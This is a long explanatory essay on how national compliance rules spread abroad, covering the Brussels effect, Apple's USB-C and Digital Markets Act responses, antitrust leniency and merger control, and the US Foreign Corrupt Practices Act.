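# Can one jurisdiction's corporate compliance rules set global technology standards? Antitrust, anti-bribery, anti-money-laundering, data protection and AI safety

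## How one jurisdiction's rules reach companies and laws elsewhere

A state makes law for its own territory, but companies and legislatures elsewhere often follow it. American law against price-fixing and foreign bribery has changed how companies behave well beyond the United States, and legislators in many countries have used European data protection law as a model. Scholars of regulation call this process diffusion. Much of the discussion uses the term "Brussels effect", which Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). It refers to the European Union's power to regulate markets worldwide through its own rules, without treaties or coercion. Artificial intelligence has made the subject more important, because the EU adopted a broad AI law in 2024 while most of the companies that train the most capable models are based in the United States.

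Whether such rules can set global technology standards is a narrower question, which depends on the difference between a compliance norm and a technology standard. A compliance norm is a legal or official expectation about how a company organises itself to obey a rule, including its controls, records, audits and the officer responsible for them. A technology standard specifies how a product or technical process must work, or how it must be tested or documented.

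Britain's offence of failure to prevent fraud, in force since September 2025, creates a compliance norm. Bartram and Witney explain in *Will Trump 2.0 Kill off the Brussels Effect?* that the offence may push a wholly non-British business to carry out fraud risk assessments and set up controls if a fraud could affect someone in the UK. Such a business can comply without changing its products. The EU's rule on phone chargers, by contrast, requires a particular connector and specifies the edition of the technical document that describes it. Two companies can appoint the same kind of compliance officer, keep the same records and pass the same audits while building different products, so a jurisdiction's compliance practices may spread worldwide without its technical standards.

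### The channels

Rules spread by several routes, often at once. The most direct is extraterritorial enforcement, in which a state applies its own law to conduct abroad and punishes the offender itself. Under the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, American prosecutors can charge an American company that bribes a minister in another country.

Market access gives foreign companies a reason to follow a state's rules. The state sets conditions for selling, listing shares or banking on its territory, and a foreign company can accept them or stay out. For example, a chemicals manufacturer anywhere in the world has to meet REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, before it sells in the EU.

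Under conditionality, a state or organization offers another government a benefit, or threatens it with a penalty, to make it change its laws. For example, countries that want to join the EU accept large parts of EU law through their accession agreements.

Legislators also copy foreign rules without being pressed to. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) said they pick European ones because EU law tends to be precise and detailed, is available in many languages, and lets a country with a small civil service in effect outsource the drafting. Data protection and pharmaceuticals are the usual examples.

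Companies already bound by a foreign rule also lobby their own governments to adopt it, because that would impose the compliance costs they have already paid on rivals that sell only at home. Companies in the regulating state can also gain when its rules cover foreign competitors. When the EU brought foreign airlines into its emissions trading scheme, one of the reasons it gave was the competitiveness of European airlines.

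International bodies are the remaining channel. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, writes recommendations that governments turn into national law. A powerful state argues for its preferred rule in committee, and the rule reaches other countries as an international recommendation rather than as that state's own.

### What the law allows

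International law gives states considerable room to regulate abroad. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality*, a state may make law for a person or for conduct if it has a "genuine connection" to them. Traditionally, there are six kinds of connection. The conduct may happen on the state's territory or have substantial effects there (most cross-border antitrust rests on such effects). The state's nationals may commit the conduct or suffer from it. The conduct may threaten the state's security or another fundamental interest, as counterfeiting does, or it may be an offence of universal concern, such as piracy or torture. Several states often have valid claims over the same conduct, and customary international law has no rule for ranking them.

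The tighter limits come from domestic law. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. Where they find no such indication, they identify the statute's focus and ask whether the relevant conduct took place in the United States. The Supreme Court split 5–4 over that second step in *Abitron v. Hectronic* (2023), with the majority requiring conduct inside the country.

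The rules on when a state may enforce its laws against foreigners also differ from the rules on when it may make laws that apply to them, so in practice a regulator needs some part of the company's business within reach, such as an office, a bank account or a shipment at the port. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold point out in *AI regulation* that customs officers can seize cars at the border, while a service delivered over the internet leaves a government much less to seize.

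### Bradford's five conditions

Market access is the channel with the most developed theory. Bradford's *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of her original article, lists five conditions a jurisdiction must meet before its rules govern business worldwide.

A jurisdiction needs a large market to influence foreign companies, and whether the market is large enough depends on how much a company sells there compared with what it sells, or could sell, elsewhere. The EU's directive on scrapped vehicles, which covers recyclable parts and toxic heavy metals, had hardly any effect on American carmakers, who sold almost no cars in Europe. Korean and Japanese manufacturers had a large European business to protect, so they adapted.

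It also needs regulatory capacity, meaning agencies with the expertise to write workable rules and the authority to fine or exclude those who break them. Bradford thought in 2014 that few jurisdictions besides the EU and the United States had this. And it must prefer strict rules, because a product that meets the strictest standard will generally meet the laxer ones too. The United States had stricter consumer and environmental rules than Europe until the 1980s, after which Europe tightened its rules and the United States did not.

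The fourth condition is that the targets of the rule cannot move away. Consumers stay where they live, so a company must either follow the regulator's rules or stop serving those consumers. Capital is far more mobile, so a heavy tax on financial transactions may send trading elsewhere. Bradford reports a dispute over whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the strict American corporate governance law that followed the collapse of Enron, raised standards worldwide or drove foreign companies to list their shares outside the United States. The act is almost entirely a compliance law, so the dispute suggests that compliance norms do not spread automatically when a big market adopts them.

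A jurisdiction that meets these four conditions gets obedience inside its own market and nothing more. For a rule to go further, the company must find it impossible or unprofitable to run one version for the regulating market and another for the rest. Bradford calls this non-divisibility, and she describes three forms of it:

- Legal. Two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. When the European Commission blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal died everywhere, although the American authorities had already cleared it.
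- Technical. Bradford's example is Google, which had trouble isolating its European data collection and so adjusted its operations worldwide. She adds that new technology may remove obstacles of this kind, and that companies have a reason to look for it.
- Economic. Dow Chemical announced that all its production would meet REACH, wherever it was sold, because separate product lines cost too much. Estée Lauder used a single safety standard for 95% of its production.

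Her counter-examples are cases where companies vary their products or practices by market. Film distributors gave DVDs region codes so they could set prices and release dates separately for each region. Carmakers fit different technology to meet different emission rules. An employer can easily give its French staff French holidays and its American staff American ones.

A rule has a de facto effect abroad when companies apply it in places where it does not legally bind them, and a de jure effect when other states write it, or a version of it, into their own law. In Bradford's account, the de facto effect comes first. Exporters adjust to the rule and then lobby for it at home, so the country's largest companies already obey it when it becomes law. She also says that other states often never adopt the rule, and that much of world business follows EU rules while those states keep their own.

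Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, notes that "Brussels effect" has become shorthand for any influence the EU has on lawmaking elsewhere. This looser usage makes evidence harder to interpret, because a foreign statute's resemblance to an EU one does not show that market forces produced it. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four routes to de jure adoption: legislators use the EU text as a blueprint, the EU promotes it in international negotiations, companies have already adjusted to EU rules, or the EU attaches conditions to something the other state wants. Only the third depends on Bradford's mechanism.

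### The company's decision as a rule

The five conditions describe a jurisdiction. Seen from inside a company they reduce to a comparison of costs, which Siegmann and Anderljung frame as the cost of differentiation against the cost of non-differentiation. Four quantities are enough to write it down:

- E is the profit the company earns in the regulating market, before it pays anything for compliance.
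- C is the cost of complying there.
- W is the extra cost of applying the rule everywhere else as well.
- S is the cost of keeping two versions.

A company that leaves the market earns nothing from it. Complying worldwide yields E − C − W, and splitting yields E − C − S. The company therefore leaves if E is less than C plus the smaller of W and S. Otherwise it stays, applying the rule worldwide if W is less than S and splitting if not.

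Suppose E is 100, C is 20, W is 30 and S is 50. The company keeps 50 if it complies worldwide and 30 if it splits, so it follows the foreign rule everywhere. If an engineer cuts S to 10, splitting leaves 70, and customers outside the regulating market lose the benefit of the rule even though the law hasn't changed. If S stays at 50 but C rises to 80, the cheapest way of staying costs 110, which is more than E, so the company leaves the regulating market.

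W includes changes in revenue as well as expenses, since a rule that makes a product more expensive or less capable loses sales wherever competitors do not follow it. W can also be negative. Bradford said in the 2021 interview that some companies will not risk telling the rest of their customers that Europeans get better treatment, and buyers elsewhere may take EU compliance as a mark of quality. S depends heavily on how early in the design process a company has to account for the rule. Siegmann and Anderljung describe "early forking", where a company has to change something fundamental at the start and then maintain two sets of technology in parallel. A setting that the company can switch by country at the end costs far less.

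Other states' choices also affect W and S. Each new country that adopts the same rule removes a market where the company could have run the laxer version, so W falls. If countries adopt different rules, the number of versions grows and S rises. Bradford points out that a company unable to separate its markets may then have to follow a combination of rules stricter than any single regulator required. That assumes the rules are compatible. Bartram and Witney note that American companies absorbed European and British requirements partly because these went "with the grain" of American law. If a company's home state starts to penalise what a foreign regulator demands, W can become prohibitive.

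The rule leaves out one lawful option, evasion, which Lancieri and colleagues define as moving an activity to a laxer jurisdiction while still supplying customers in the stricter one. Google scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where it could claim fair use, and showed the results to readers in Europe, where the scanning might have infringed copyright. Governments can respond by extending the reach of their laws. The US Congress did so with the CLOUD Act of 2018, after a court held that Microsoft did not have to hand over to the FBI emails stored in Europe. Such laws remain the exception.

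A more serious weakness is that outsiders rarely see W and S. They tend to infer them from what the company did. If they do, the rule will fit whatever happened and can't be used for prediction. It is useful only where there is independent evidence about the costs, or where someone made the prediction beforehand.

### One company, two answers

Apple has faced two EU rules within a few years and responded to them in opposite ways.

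The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2380* (2022), the common-charger rule, covers thirteen kinds of device listed in its annex, from mobile phones to laptops. Any of them that charges by cable must have a USB Type-C socket as described in the standard EN IEC 62680-1-3:2021, and devices that charge above certain power levels must also support a named fast-charging protocol. Member states had to apply these rules from 28 December 2024, or from 28 April 2026 for laptops.

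Apple had resisted the change, long defending its own Lightning connector as more secure, according to Inquirer's *Apple bows to EU and unveils iPhone with USB-C charger* (2023). Then, more than fifteen months before the EU deadline, Apple (2023) launched the iPhone 15 with USB-C. The press release lists more than forty countries and regions for the first week of sales, including the United States, China and India, and twenty-one more a week later. Its footnotes identify features that differ by country, such as emergency calls by satellite, which then worked in fourteen, but there is no such footnote for the connector. Apple called USB-C "a universally accepted standard" and did not mention the EU.

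In terms of the rule, S was the cost of designing, making and stocking a second iPhone, and W was whatever Lightning was still worth to Apple outside Europe. W was probably small by 2023. Apple already used USB-C on its Macs and iPads, most rivals used it on their phones, and the directive's preamble describes the technology as "in global use". The EU may have affected when Apple switched more than whether it did. The EU made the specification compulsory but did not invent it. It was developed through international standardisation, and a European standards body then adopted it.

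The second rule is the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which puts special duties on very large platforms that the EU designates as "gatekeepers". Among other things, Apple has to let iPhone users in the EU install apps from outside its App Store. Apple (2024) announced the changes in January 2024, including more than 600 new software interfaces for developers. Fortune (2024) reported that Apple considered the changes a security risk and was making them only to comply. In its *Update on apps distributed in the European Union* (2024), Apple told developers that the new options covered the 27 member states and "do not apply to apps distributed anywhere else in the world".

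Building six hundred interfaces was expensive, so S was substantial. But W was the loss of control over app distribution, and of some commission, in every other country where Apple does business. In 2022, before the Act applied, Siegmann and Anderljung guessed that much of it would have no strong de facto effect because differentiation would cost little. They were right about Apple, and a correct prediction is stronger evidence than an explanation after the event.

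Any spread so far has come country by country. Baksheev, in *Apple's new iOS terms in the EU are live*, reports that the iPhone opened to rival app stores in Japan in December 2025 and in Brazil in June 2026. (He runs one of those rival stores, Onside, which is a reason for caution about his judgments of Apple but not about the dates.) The sequence alone does not show that either country copied the EU.

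Other companies also bear part of the cost of splitting. Apple lets browsers run on their own engines, the core software that displays web pages, only in the EU and Japan. According to HeadTopics' *Streit um Browser-Engines*, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considers this unworkable because it would have to build a separate app package for the EU. Google has not used the option for Chrome either. So the option promised by the DMA remains largely unused even in the EU, and Apple's own S does not include the expense to other companies.

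Enforcement inside the EU has been slow and is still in dispute. The Commission fined Apple €500 million, and in July 2026 Apple lost a court challenge to its gatekeeper status, as Dent (2026) reported in *Apple loses legal fight over its App Store 'gatekeeper' status in Europe*. On 1 October 2026 Apple replaced a €0.50 charge for each first annual install above a million with a 5% commission on digital sales. Baksheev puts alternative stores' share of iPhone app distribution at well under 1%. PocketGamer.biz's *Apple’s new EU App Store terms face backlash* describes an open letter from eighteen organisations that regard the new terms as a breach too. They object in particular to a 15% fee when developers direct users to offers elsewhere, which the Act requires gatekeepers to allow free of charge.

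### Adoption, enforcement, technical content

Antitrust, bribery, money laundering, data protection and AI differ in almost every detail, but the same three questions can be put to each.

Companies outside the jurisdiction may have adopted the rule in practice, or other states may have adopted it in their statutes. Evidence that one has happened does not show that the other has.

A legislature can quickly pass a law that resembles a foreign one, but the authority responsible for applying it may have no staff. The enforcement gap is the difference between a state's adoption of a rule and its application of that rule to companies. Investigations, fines and refused permissions are evidence of enforcement.

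The charger directive set technical requirements by incorporating a specification that engineers had already written. The app-store duties mostly left the technical design to Apple, and Apple's critics say it used that freedom to make what the duties required hard to use.

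## Antitrust: cartel leniency, merger control and the rivalry of two models

Antitrust law, which most countries call competition law, forbids companies to fix prices together, keeps dominant companies from shutting out rivals, and lets the state stop mergers that would leave too little competition. The United States passed its founding antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, in 1890. European competition law came with the Treaty of Rome in 1957, and large companies have since had to deal with two powerful authorities that often disagree.

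### Alcoa and the states that objected

At first American courts did not apply the Sherman Act to conduct abroad. In 1909, in a dispute between two American banana companies over events in Central America, the Supreme Court held that the law of the place where someone acts decides whether the act is lawful. That changed in 1945, in the government's suit against Alcoa, which dominated American aluminium production, and Aluminum Limited, a Canadian company that had taken over Alcoa's foreign plants in 1928. Limited had joined French, German, Swiss and British producers in a cartel that set production quotas. From 1936 the members counted sales to the United States against their quotas, which gave each a reason to send less metal there.

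The Supreme Court could not hear the case because too many justices had recused themselves, so a federal appeals court in New York gave the final ruling. Judge Learned Hand held that the Sherman Act covered an agreement foreign companies made abroad if they intended it to affect American imports and it did. Lawyers call this the effects doctrine.

Foreign governments objected, partly because of American legal procedures. A private plaintiff who wins an American antitrust case collects three times its loss, and American courts order defendants to produce documents even from abroad. In 1947, after American investigators demanded the records of Canadian paper companies, Ontario forbade companies to send business records out of the province in response to such demands.

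The worst quarrel concerned uranium. Westinghouse, an American reactor builder that had promised its customers uranium at fixed prices, sued 29 producers in 1976 after the market price had risen several-fold. Some of the producers' home governments had encouraged the cartel. Australia quickly banned the handover of evidence, and Britain passed a "blocking statute", the Protection of Trading Interests Act, in 1980. Under that act a minister can forbid a company to obey a foreign order, and British courts may not enforce a foreign award of multiple damages. A company that has paid such an award can sue in Britain to recover the part above the plaintiff's actual loss. Blocking statutes can leave a company with assets in both countries unable to obey one government without defying the other.

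The conflict eased during the 1980s and 1990s. In 1982 Congress limited the Sherman Act's reach over foreign trade to conduct with a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable" effect in the United States. The American authorities also signed cooperation agreements with Germany, Australia, Canada and, in 1991, the European Commission. Under the 1991 agreement, each side can ask the other to act against conduct on the other's territory that harms the side asking.

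Meanwhile other states claimed the same power. Germany's competition statute of 1957 already covered restraints abroad that had effects in Germany. In 1988 the European Court of Justice upheld the Commission's power over foreign wood pulp producers who had agreed on prices outside the Community and charged them inside it. The court avoided the word "effects", but a lower EU court accepted an effects test in 1999, in a case about a merger of South African platinum mines. China's antimonopoly law of 2007 covers conduct abroad that restricts competition in China. Governments had reason enough to copy the doctrine because it gave them power over foreign cartels, and market pressure on companies had little to do with its spread.

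### Why the first to confess goes free

A cartel operates in secret, and its members hold most of the evidence. A leniency programme lets them trade that evidence for immunity. OECD's *Challenges and Co-Ordination of Leniency Programmes* (2018), a background note from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, describes features that most programmes share:

1. A company discovers that its staff have fixed prices. Its lawyers ask the competition authority for a "marker", which records the time of the application and holds the company's place in the queue.
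2. The company has a limited period to question its staff, collect documents and complete its application.
3. The first company to qualify gets full immunity. Later ones can get at most a reduced fine.
4. The company must keep cooperating until the case ends, or it can lose its immunity.

Suppose two companies have fixed prices in one country, where the fine is 100 each. If both stay silent, the authority has a one-in-five chance of convicting them, so each faces an expected fine of 20. If both confess, each has an even chance of confessing first, and the other pays the full fine.

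| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A pays 20, B pays 20 | A pays 100, B pays 0 |
| **A confesses** | A pays 0, B pays 100 | A pays 50, B pays 50 |

Whatever B does, A pays less by confessing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore confess and expect to pay 50, although they would have paid 20 if neither had confessed. Without the programme, confessing would cost A 100, so it would never confess.

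The table leaves out what the cartel would earn if it continued. Suppose that is worth another 30 to each company. If both keep quiet, each now expects to come out 10 ahead, which beats the zero it gets by confessing. But if A thinks B is about to confess, A still does better by trying to confess first, so the programme then works through mistrust. It also needs some prospect that the authority will find the cartel by itself. If the chance of conviction rises from one in five to one in two, silence costs an expected 50 against a gain of 30, and A confesses even if it trusts B completely. The OECD note therefore lists a high risk of detection among the preconditions, along with heavy sanctions and predictable treatment of applicants.

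Leniency programmes give a company's lawyers a strong reason to audit the sales department before competitors audit theirs, even though the programmes don't require companies to set up internal controls. A rule about fines can therefore spread a compliance norm.

### Confessing in several countries

Now suppose that A and B also fixed prices in a second country, which fines them 80 each and has no leniency programme. If both stay silent, A faces an expected fine of 20 at home and, with the same one-in-five chance of being fined, 16 abroad, or 36 in total. If A confesses at home, it pays nothing there, but the second authority learns of the cartel. If that authority then has a three-in-four chance of convicting A, the expected fine abroad rises to 60, so A stays silent. Once the second country adopts a leniency programme, A can confess in both countries and pay nothing, and the first country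 gets a case it would otherwise have missed.

Under the effects doctrine, every country where a cartel raised prices can punish it. In the vitamin cartels of the 1990s, the French company Rhône-Poulenc confessed to the US Justice Department, and in 1999 Hoffmann-La Roche of Switzerland pleaded guilty in the United States and paid $500 million. In 2001 the European Commission fined eight companies a total of €855 million for the cartels. It spared Rhône-Poulenc's successor, Aventis, the fines for vitamins A and E because Aventis had been the first to cooperate with the Commission as well.

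But each extra programme also creates problems, because immunity in one country does not carry over to another and some requirements conflict. The OECD note reports that some authorities want the cartel to stop before a company applies, while others want it to continue until they have prepared their raids. DHL, the delivery company, applied to the European Commission in June 2007 over a cartel in freight forwarding and to the Italian authority in July. The Commission gave it conditional immunity for sea, air and road freight, but then left road freight to the national authorities. The Italian authority had read DHL's application as covering only sea and air. By the time DHL corrected this, two competitors had confessed to the road cartel. One of them, Schenker, got full immunity in Italy, and DHL got 49% off its fine. The Court of Justice held in 2016 that the European and national programmes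 have no legal link. Foreign bribery cases raise a similar problem of multiple punishment, and Brewster's *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements* describes how prosecutors in those cases increasingly negotiate settlements jointly.

### How far leniency spread, and where it works

The United States introduced the first leniency programme in 1978. Few companies used it until 1993, when the Justice Department made immunity automatic for the first company to come forward before an investigation began. The EU followed in 1996, and Britain and Germany in 2000. The OECD counted more than 60 programmes in 2018, including one in every member country. In its 2019 recommendation on hard core cartels, it called on governments to have effective ones.

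It is not clear whether the United States or the EU deserves the credit for the spread of leniency programmes. The design is American, and Heim, Hüschelrath and colleagues (2022), in *The Anticompetitive Effect of Minority Share Acquisitions*, say that many countries introduced similar programmes after the American revision of 1993 had succeeded. Bradford, Chilton and colleagues (2019), in *The Global Dominance of European Competition Law Over American Antitrust Law*, report from what they call initial research that leniency programmes became global only after the EU had copied them. These accounts could both be true if the United States supplied the idea and the EU spread it.

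Many jurisdictions have adopted leniency programmes, but a few receive most of the applications. The OECD (2022) found that four jurisdictions received 53.1% of all applications between 2015 and 2020, and the top twenty received 91.2%. Lapenta (2023) reports in *The future of leniency programmes* that only three of thirteen programmes in Latin America and the Caribbean drew at least one application a year.

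Heim and colleagues found evidence of the same gap in company behaviour. They studied purchases of minority stakes in domestic competitors in 63 countries, 54 of which introduced a leniency programme between 1990 and 2013. A company that owns part of a rival shares the rival's losses, so buying a stake can reassure a cartel partner or soften competition after a cartel collapses. Such purchases jumped within a year or two of a programme's introduction, but only where antitrust enforcement was effective, cartel offences carried criminal penalties and corruption was low.

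The jump also suggests that companies partly escaped the programmes. *The effects of global leniency programs on margins and mergers* (Dong, Massa and Zaldokas, 2019) found that programmes introduced from 1990 to 2012 reduced companies' gross margins, as one would expect if cartels were failing. It also found that companies responded with more mergers, which hurt their business customers.

In theory, a leniency programme can also lead to more cartels, and Harrington and Chang (2015) derive plausible conditions for this in *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer Cartels?* Lapenta describes how it could happen. Confessions take few resources to handle, so an authority moves its staff away from finding cartels on its own, and companies stop fearing discovery. Almost every cartel the Commission punished between 2006 and 2017 came to light through an immunity applicant.

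Applications then fell by 65% across 51 jurisdictions between 2015 and 2021. Nobody can observe how many cartels remain hidden, so the fall could reflect either deterrence or a weaker threat to cartels. Lapenta doubts that deterrence explains it, because some American and EU studies suggest that the share of undetected cartels is high and has stayed fairly stable. Applications recovered to 383 in 2023, the highest figure since 2016 (OECD 2025).

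### One refusal stops a merger

The European Commission's veto ended General Electric's purchase of Honeywell everywhere, because a merger is legally non-divisible in Bradford's sense. The two American companies had agreed to merge in October 2000. The EU had jurisdiction because its merger rules depend on sales rather than nationality, and broadly apply when the companies together sell more than €5 billion a year worldwide and at least two of them each sell more than €250 million in the EU. Companies must wait for clearance before they complete the deal, and the Commission can fine those that don't up to 10% of their turnover.

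The US Justice Department cleared GE's purchase of Honeywell in May 2001 on fairly light conditions. The European Commission prohibited it in July because it feared that GE could offer aircraft makers a package of its jet engines, its aircraft leasing and Honeywell's cockpit electronics that rivals could not match. GE could in theory have gone ahead by giving up its own and Honeywell's European business, but the purchase was not worth that.

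Bradford, Chilton and colleagues summarise the result as "the most stringent regulator wins". They trace the disagreement to American officials worrying more about blocking a harmless deal, and Europeans about allowing a harmful one. In 2005, long after GE and Honeywell had abandoned their merger, the EU's General Court rejected the Commission's reasoning about selling products in packages, but upheld the prohibition because the companies' businesses overlapped in some kinds of engine.

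A veto of this kind blocks a merger worldwide without changing other countries' laws. American merger law stayed as it was, and American officials publicly criticised the decision. Companies can resolve some objections by selling local operations, which lets the rest of the merger go ahead. In 2016, for example, the Commission approved AB InBev's purchase of the brewer SABMiller for more than $100 billion on condition that AB InBev sold beer businesses in Europe. Vetoes may still become more common, as the OECD reports that merger control activity has increased over the past decade while competition enforcement overall has declined.

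### Whose law did other countries copy?

Statutes are easier to compare than enforcement. With more than 100 research assistants, Bradford, Chilton and colleagues collected the competition laws of 126 countries, including every amendment up to 2010. They recorded which of 36 provisions each law contained, covering the authority's powers, merger control, agreements between companies, and abuse of a dominant position. They then measured how closely each country's provisions correlated with those of the European Union and the United States. A score of 1 means that two laws match on all 36 provisions, and −1 means that they differ on all of them.

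Outside the EU's member states, the average correlation with American competition law fell from 0.29 in 1950 to 0.17 in 2010. The correlation with European law rose from 0.06, when the EU first had a competition law, to 0.32 in 2010. In 1985, 17 countries had laws closer to the European model and 11 had laws closer to the American. By 2010 the figures were 71 and 22. Brazil, China, India and South Korea were by then closer to the European model, while Canada, Australia and Japan stayed closer to the American.

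As a second test, the researchers looked for borrowed wording, using three phrases from American statutes, such as "substantially lessen competition", and six from European ones. In 2010, 51% of the non-member countries used only European phrases, 10% used only American phrases, and 24% used neither. Testing more European phrases made European matches more likely. But this does not explain the whole gap, because the most common European phrase appeared in the laws of 48 countries and the most common American one in 25.

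Much American antitrust law is in court judgments, which might also make the American score look low. The researchers recoded American law to include the major cases, and the decline remained. An average correlation of 0.32 is still modest. Most laws mix elements of both models, and in merger control the European lead is slight.

The paper's evidence on causes is less systematic. By 2010 the EU had signed 88 trade agreements with non-members, and 64 of them required the parties to have or adopt a competition law. Turkey had no competition statute before it negotiated its customs union with the EU in 1995. The agreement obliged it to make its rules compatible with European ones, and it did. The United States had signed only 18 trade agreements and preferred to keep antitrust out of trade policy, partly because it feared that trade concerns would dilute antitrust. EU law was also easy to copy,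 as in other fields. Ecuador copied Spain's statute almost word for word, and Spain had taken its content from the EU. EU law also allowed for aims besides efficiency, and 61 jurisdictions wrote such aims into their first competition law.

The researchers also mention lobbying by exporters, but their data do not test this. Treaty conditions and drafting convenience would explain much of the pattern even if no company had changed its behaviour.

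### What countries did next

A law can drift after its adoption. Bradford, Chilton and Linos (2022), in *Dynamic Diffusion*, used the same data for 1958 to 2010 to follow how national laws moved relative to the EU's, again leaving out member states. For each country they calculated the share of the 36 provisions on which it agreed with the EU, first when it had an antitrust law in or after 1958 and then in 2010. Iceland went from 21 matching provisions in 1993 to 32. The paper sorts countries into three groups:

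- Convergence (47%): the country amended its law and kept or raised its level of agreement with the EU.
- Customization (28%): the country amended its law and ended up further from the EU.
- Stagnation (25%): the country never amended its law.

According to the paper's conclusion, a majority of countries converged, but the figure is 47%, and it includes countries whose agreement with EU law merely held steady. EU law also changed over the period, so a country's agreement could fall even if its own law stayed the same.

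To explain the differences the researchers borrowed the gravity equation from trade economics, according to which two countries trade more the larger their economies and the shorter the distance between them. Their version is:

change in agreement = β₁ × log(GDP) + β₂ × log(distance) + β₃ × initial agreement + error

Distance is measured from the country to Belgium. The equation includes the initial level because a country that already agrees with the EU on nearly everything has little room to move closer. As predicted, β₁ was positive and β₂ negative, and both results held in 64 versions of the regression with different control variables. Economic size and distance explained slightly more than the volume of trade with the EU did.

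The effect is moderate. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of GDP is associated with a rise of 0.09 in agreement, or about three provisions out of 36. It is unclear whether the GDP term measures total GDP or GDP per head, because the paper's theory is about economic size but its description of one chart refers to GDP per head. The two measures would rank a large poor country and a small rich one quite differently.

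Australia fits the theory's prediction for a rich and distant country. It based its 1906 statute on American law. In 1965 it drew on British law but left out merger control so that its industries could grow, and in 1974 it adopted the American test for mergers. In 2009 it introduced criminal penalties for cartels, which the EU does not have.

Russia shows that countries with similar antitrust statutes may enforce them very differently. It modelled its first antitrust law, in 1991, on European law, and in 2006 it lowered the market share at which it presumes dominance from 65% to 50%, citing practice in EU member states. It then used the law to control prices and pursue an unusually large number of dominance cases. According to the 2019 paper, cases against excessive prices are extremely rare in Europe and common in Russia. Enforcement gaps usually involve too little enforcement, but Russia's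 came from active use of the law in cases that European authorities rarely bring.

### Microsoft's protocols

None of the 36 provisions specifies how a company must build anything. Antitrust came closest to setting technical requirements in orders against single companies, the best-known being the European Commission's March 2004 decision against Microsoft. Sun Microsystems had complained in 1998 that Microsoft withheld the information Sun's servers needed to work properly with Windows computers. The Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered two changes.

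Microsoft had to offer a version of Windows without its media player. It did so only in Europe and at the same price as the full version, so computer makers had no reason to install it. South Korea made a similar order in 2005, which Bradford, Chilton and colleagues cite as an example of a country following the EU's lead. Microsoft had warned that it might withdraw Windows from Korea, but it produced separate Korean editions instead. It limited each edition to the jurisdiction that required it, as Apple later did with its app-store changes.

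It also had to give competitors complete and accurate specifications of the protocols through which Windows servers share files, run printers and manage user accounts, but not the source code. In 2006 the Commission imposed a further penalty of €280.5 million because the documents were still incomplete. After losing in court in September 2007, Microsoft cut its price for the information to a single payment of €10,000 and its royalty for a worldwide patent licence from 5.95% to 0.4%. The developers of Samba, free software that lets other systems work in Windows networks, then obtained the documents. In February 2008 Microsoft put more than 30,000 pages of protocol documentation on its website, free to read anywhere.

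The media player remedy was easier to limit to Europe than the protocol remedy. Leaving out a media player takes little work, and a company can choose where to sell the result. Server software sells worldwide, and a competitor that has learned a protocol to serve European customers will use it for the others too, so a licence for Europe alone would have been worth little. The EU was only partly responsible for the disclosure, however, because Microsoft's settlement with the US government, which a court approved in 2002, already obliged it to license the protocols that Windows desktops use to communicate with its servers.

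Even in this case, Microsoft rather than the Commission had designed the protocols, for its own products. The Commission's order turned them into something close to a public standard by making the company document them, but this took almost four years and covered only one company's software.

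## Foreign bribery: from an American statute to shared prosecutions

Governments adopted the effects doctrine in antitrust because it gave them power over foreign cartels. A law against bribing foreign officials mostly restrains a country's own exporters, who may lose contracts to rivals that still pay bribes. Few governments wanted such a law. The United States passed one in 1977 but hardly used it for twenty years. Since then, American prosecutors have applied it to companies from all over the world, and some other governments have joined them.

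### A statute that waited for a treaty

After the Watergate scandal, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that more than 400 American companies had paid foreign officials hundreds of millions of dollars in bribes. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA).

The act has two parts. The first makes it a crime to offer a foreign official anything of value to win or keep business. It covers American citizens and companies, "issuers" (companies of any nationality that list their securities on an American exchange), and anyone who furthers a bribe while on American territory. The second part applies only to issuers, which must keep accurate books and maintain internal accounting controls. A company can violate this part without bribing anyone. The Justice Department brings the criminal cases, and the SEC brings civil cases against issuers.

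Prosecutors brought few cases before the late 1990s. Brewster explains that American officials feared strong enforcement would disadvantage American companies while their competitors could still pay bribes. Until the early 1990s, many governments let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income. The United States therefore pressed other exporting countries for a common rule. In December 1997, the 29 members of the OECD and five other states signed the Anti-Bribery Convention, which requires each country to make foreign bribery a crime and adopt accounting rules like those in the FCPA. Forty-six states have now ratified it.

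Brewster argues that the treaty made large-scale American enforcement possible. It weakened the competitive objection, because the home countries of the main rivals had accepted the same prohibition, and it gave American prosecutors legal cover to pursue those rivals. The American negotiators worried more about other members failing to enforce the convention than about several states prosecuting the same company, so they asked for broad jurisdiction and got it. A member can prosecute if any part of the offence takes place on its territory. If several members can prosecute, they only have to consult each other, and international law has no rule against punishing a company twice for the same bribe.

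Mark Pieth, a Swiss law professor who observed the negotiations, concluded that "even the slightest of connections" to American territory would be enough for jurisdiction. In practice, an email sent through the United States or a payment through an American bank can provide that connection. Foreign governments had fought American antitrust cases with blocking statutes, but in bribery cases they had already agreed to the principle by treaty.

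The timing fits this explanation, since prosecutions rose in the early 2000s. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also made companies examine their accounts more closely, which may have uncovered more bribes.

### Prosecuting other countries' companies

Large foreign companies list in New York because American investors have so much capital. BP, Petrobras, Ericsson, Rio Tinto and Alibaba have all done so, along with more than 280 Chinese companies. The United States gets its power here from its stock market, and a company can fall under the FCPA even if it sells nothing to Americans.

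Norway had already fined its oil company Statoil $3 million for bribing Iranian officials when the Justice Department brought its own case. Statoil paid another $10.5 million and had to hire a compliance consultant.

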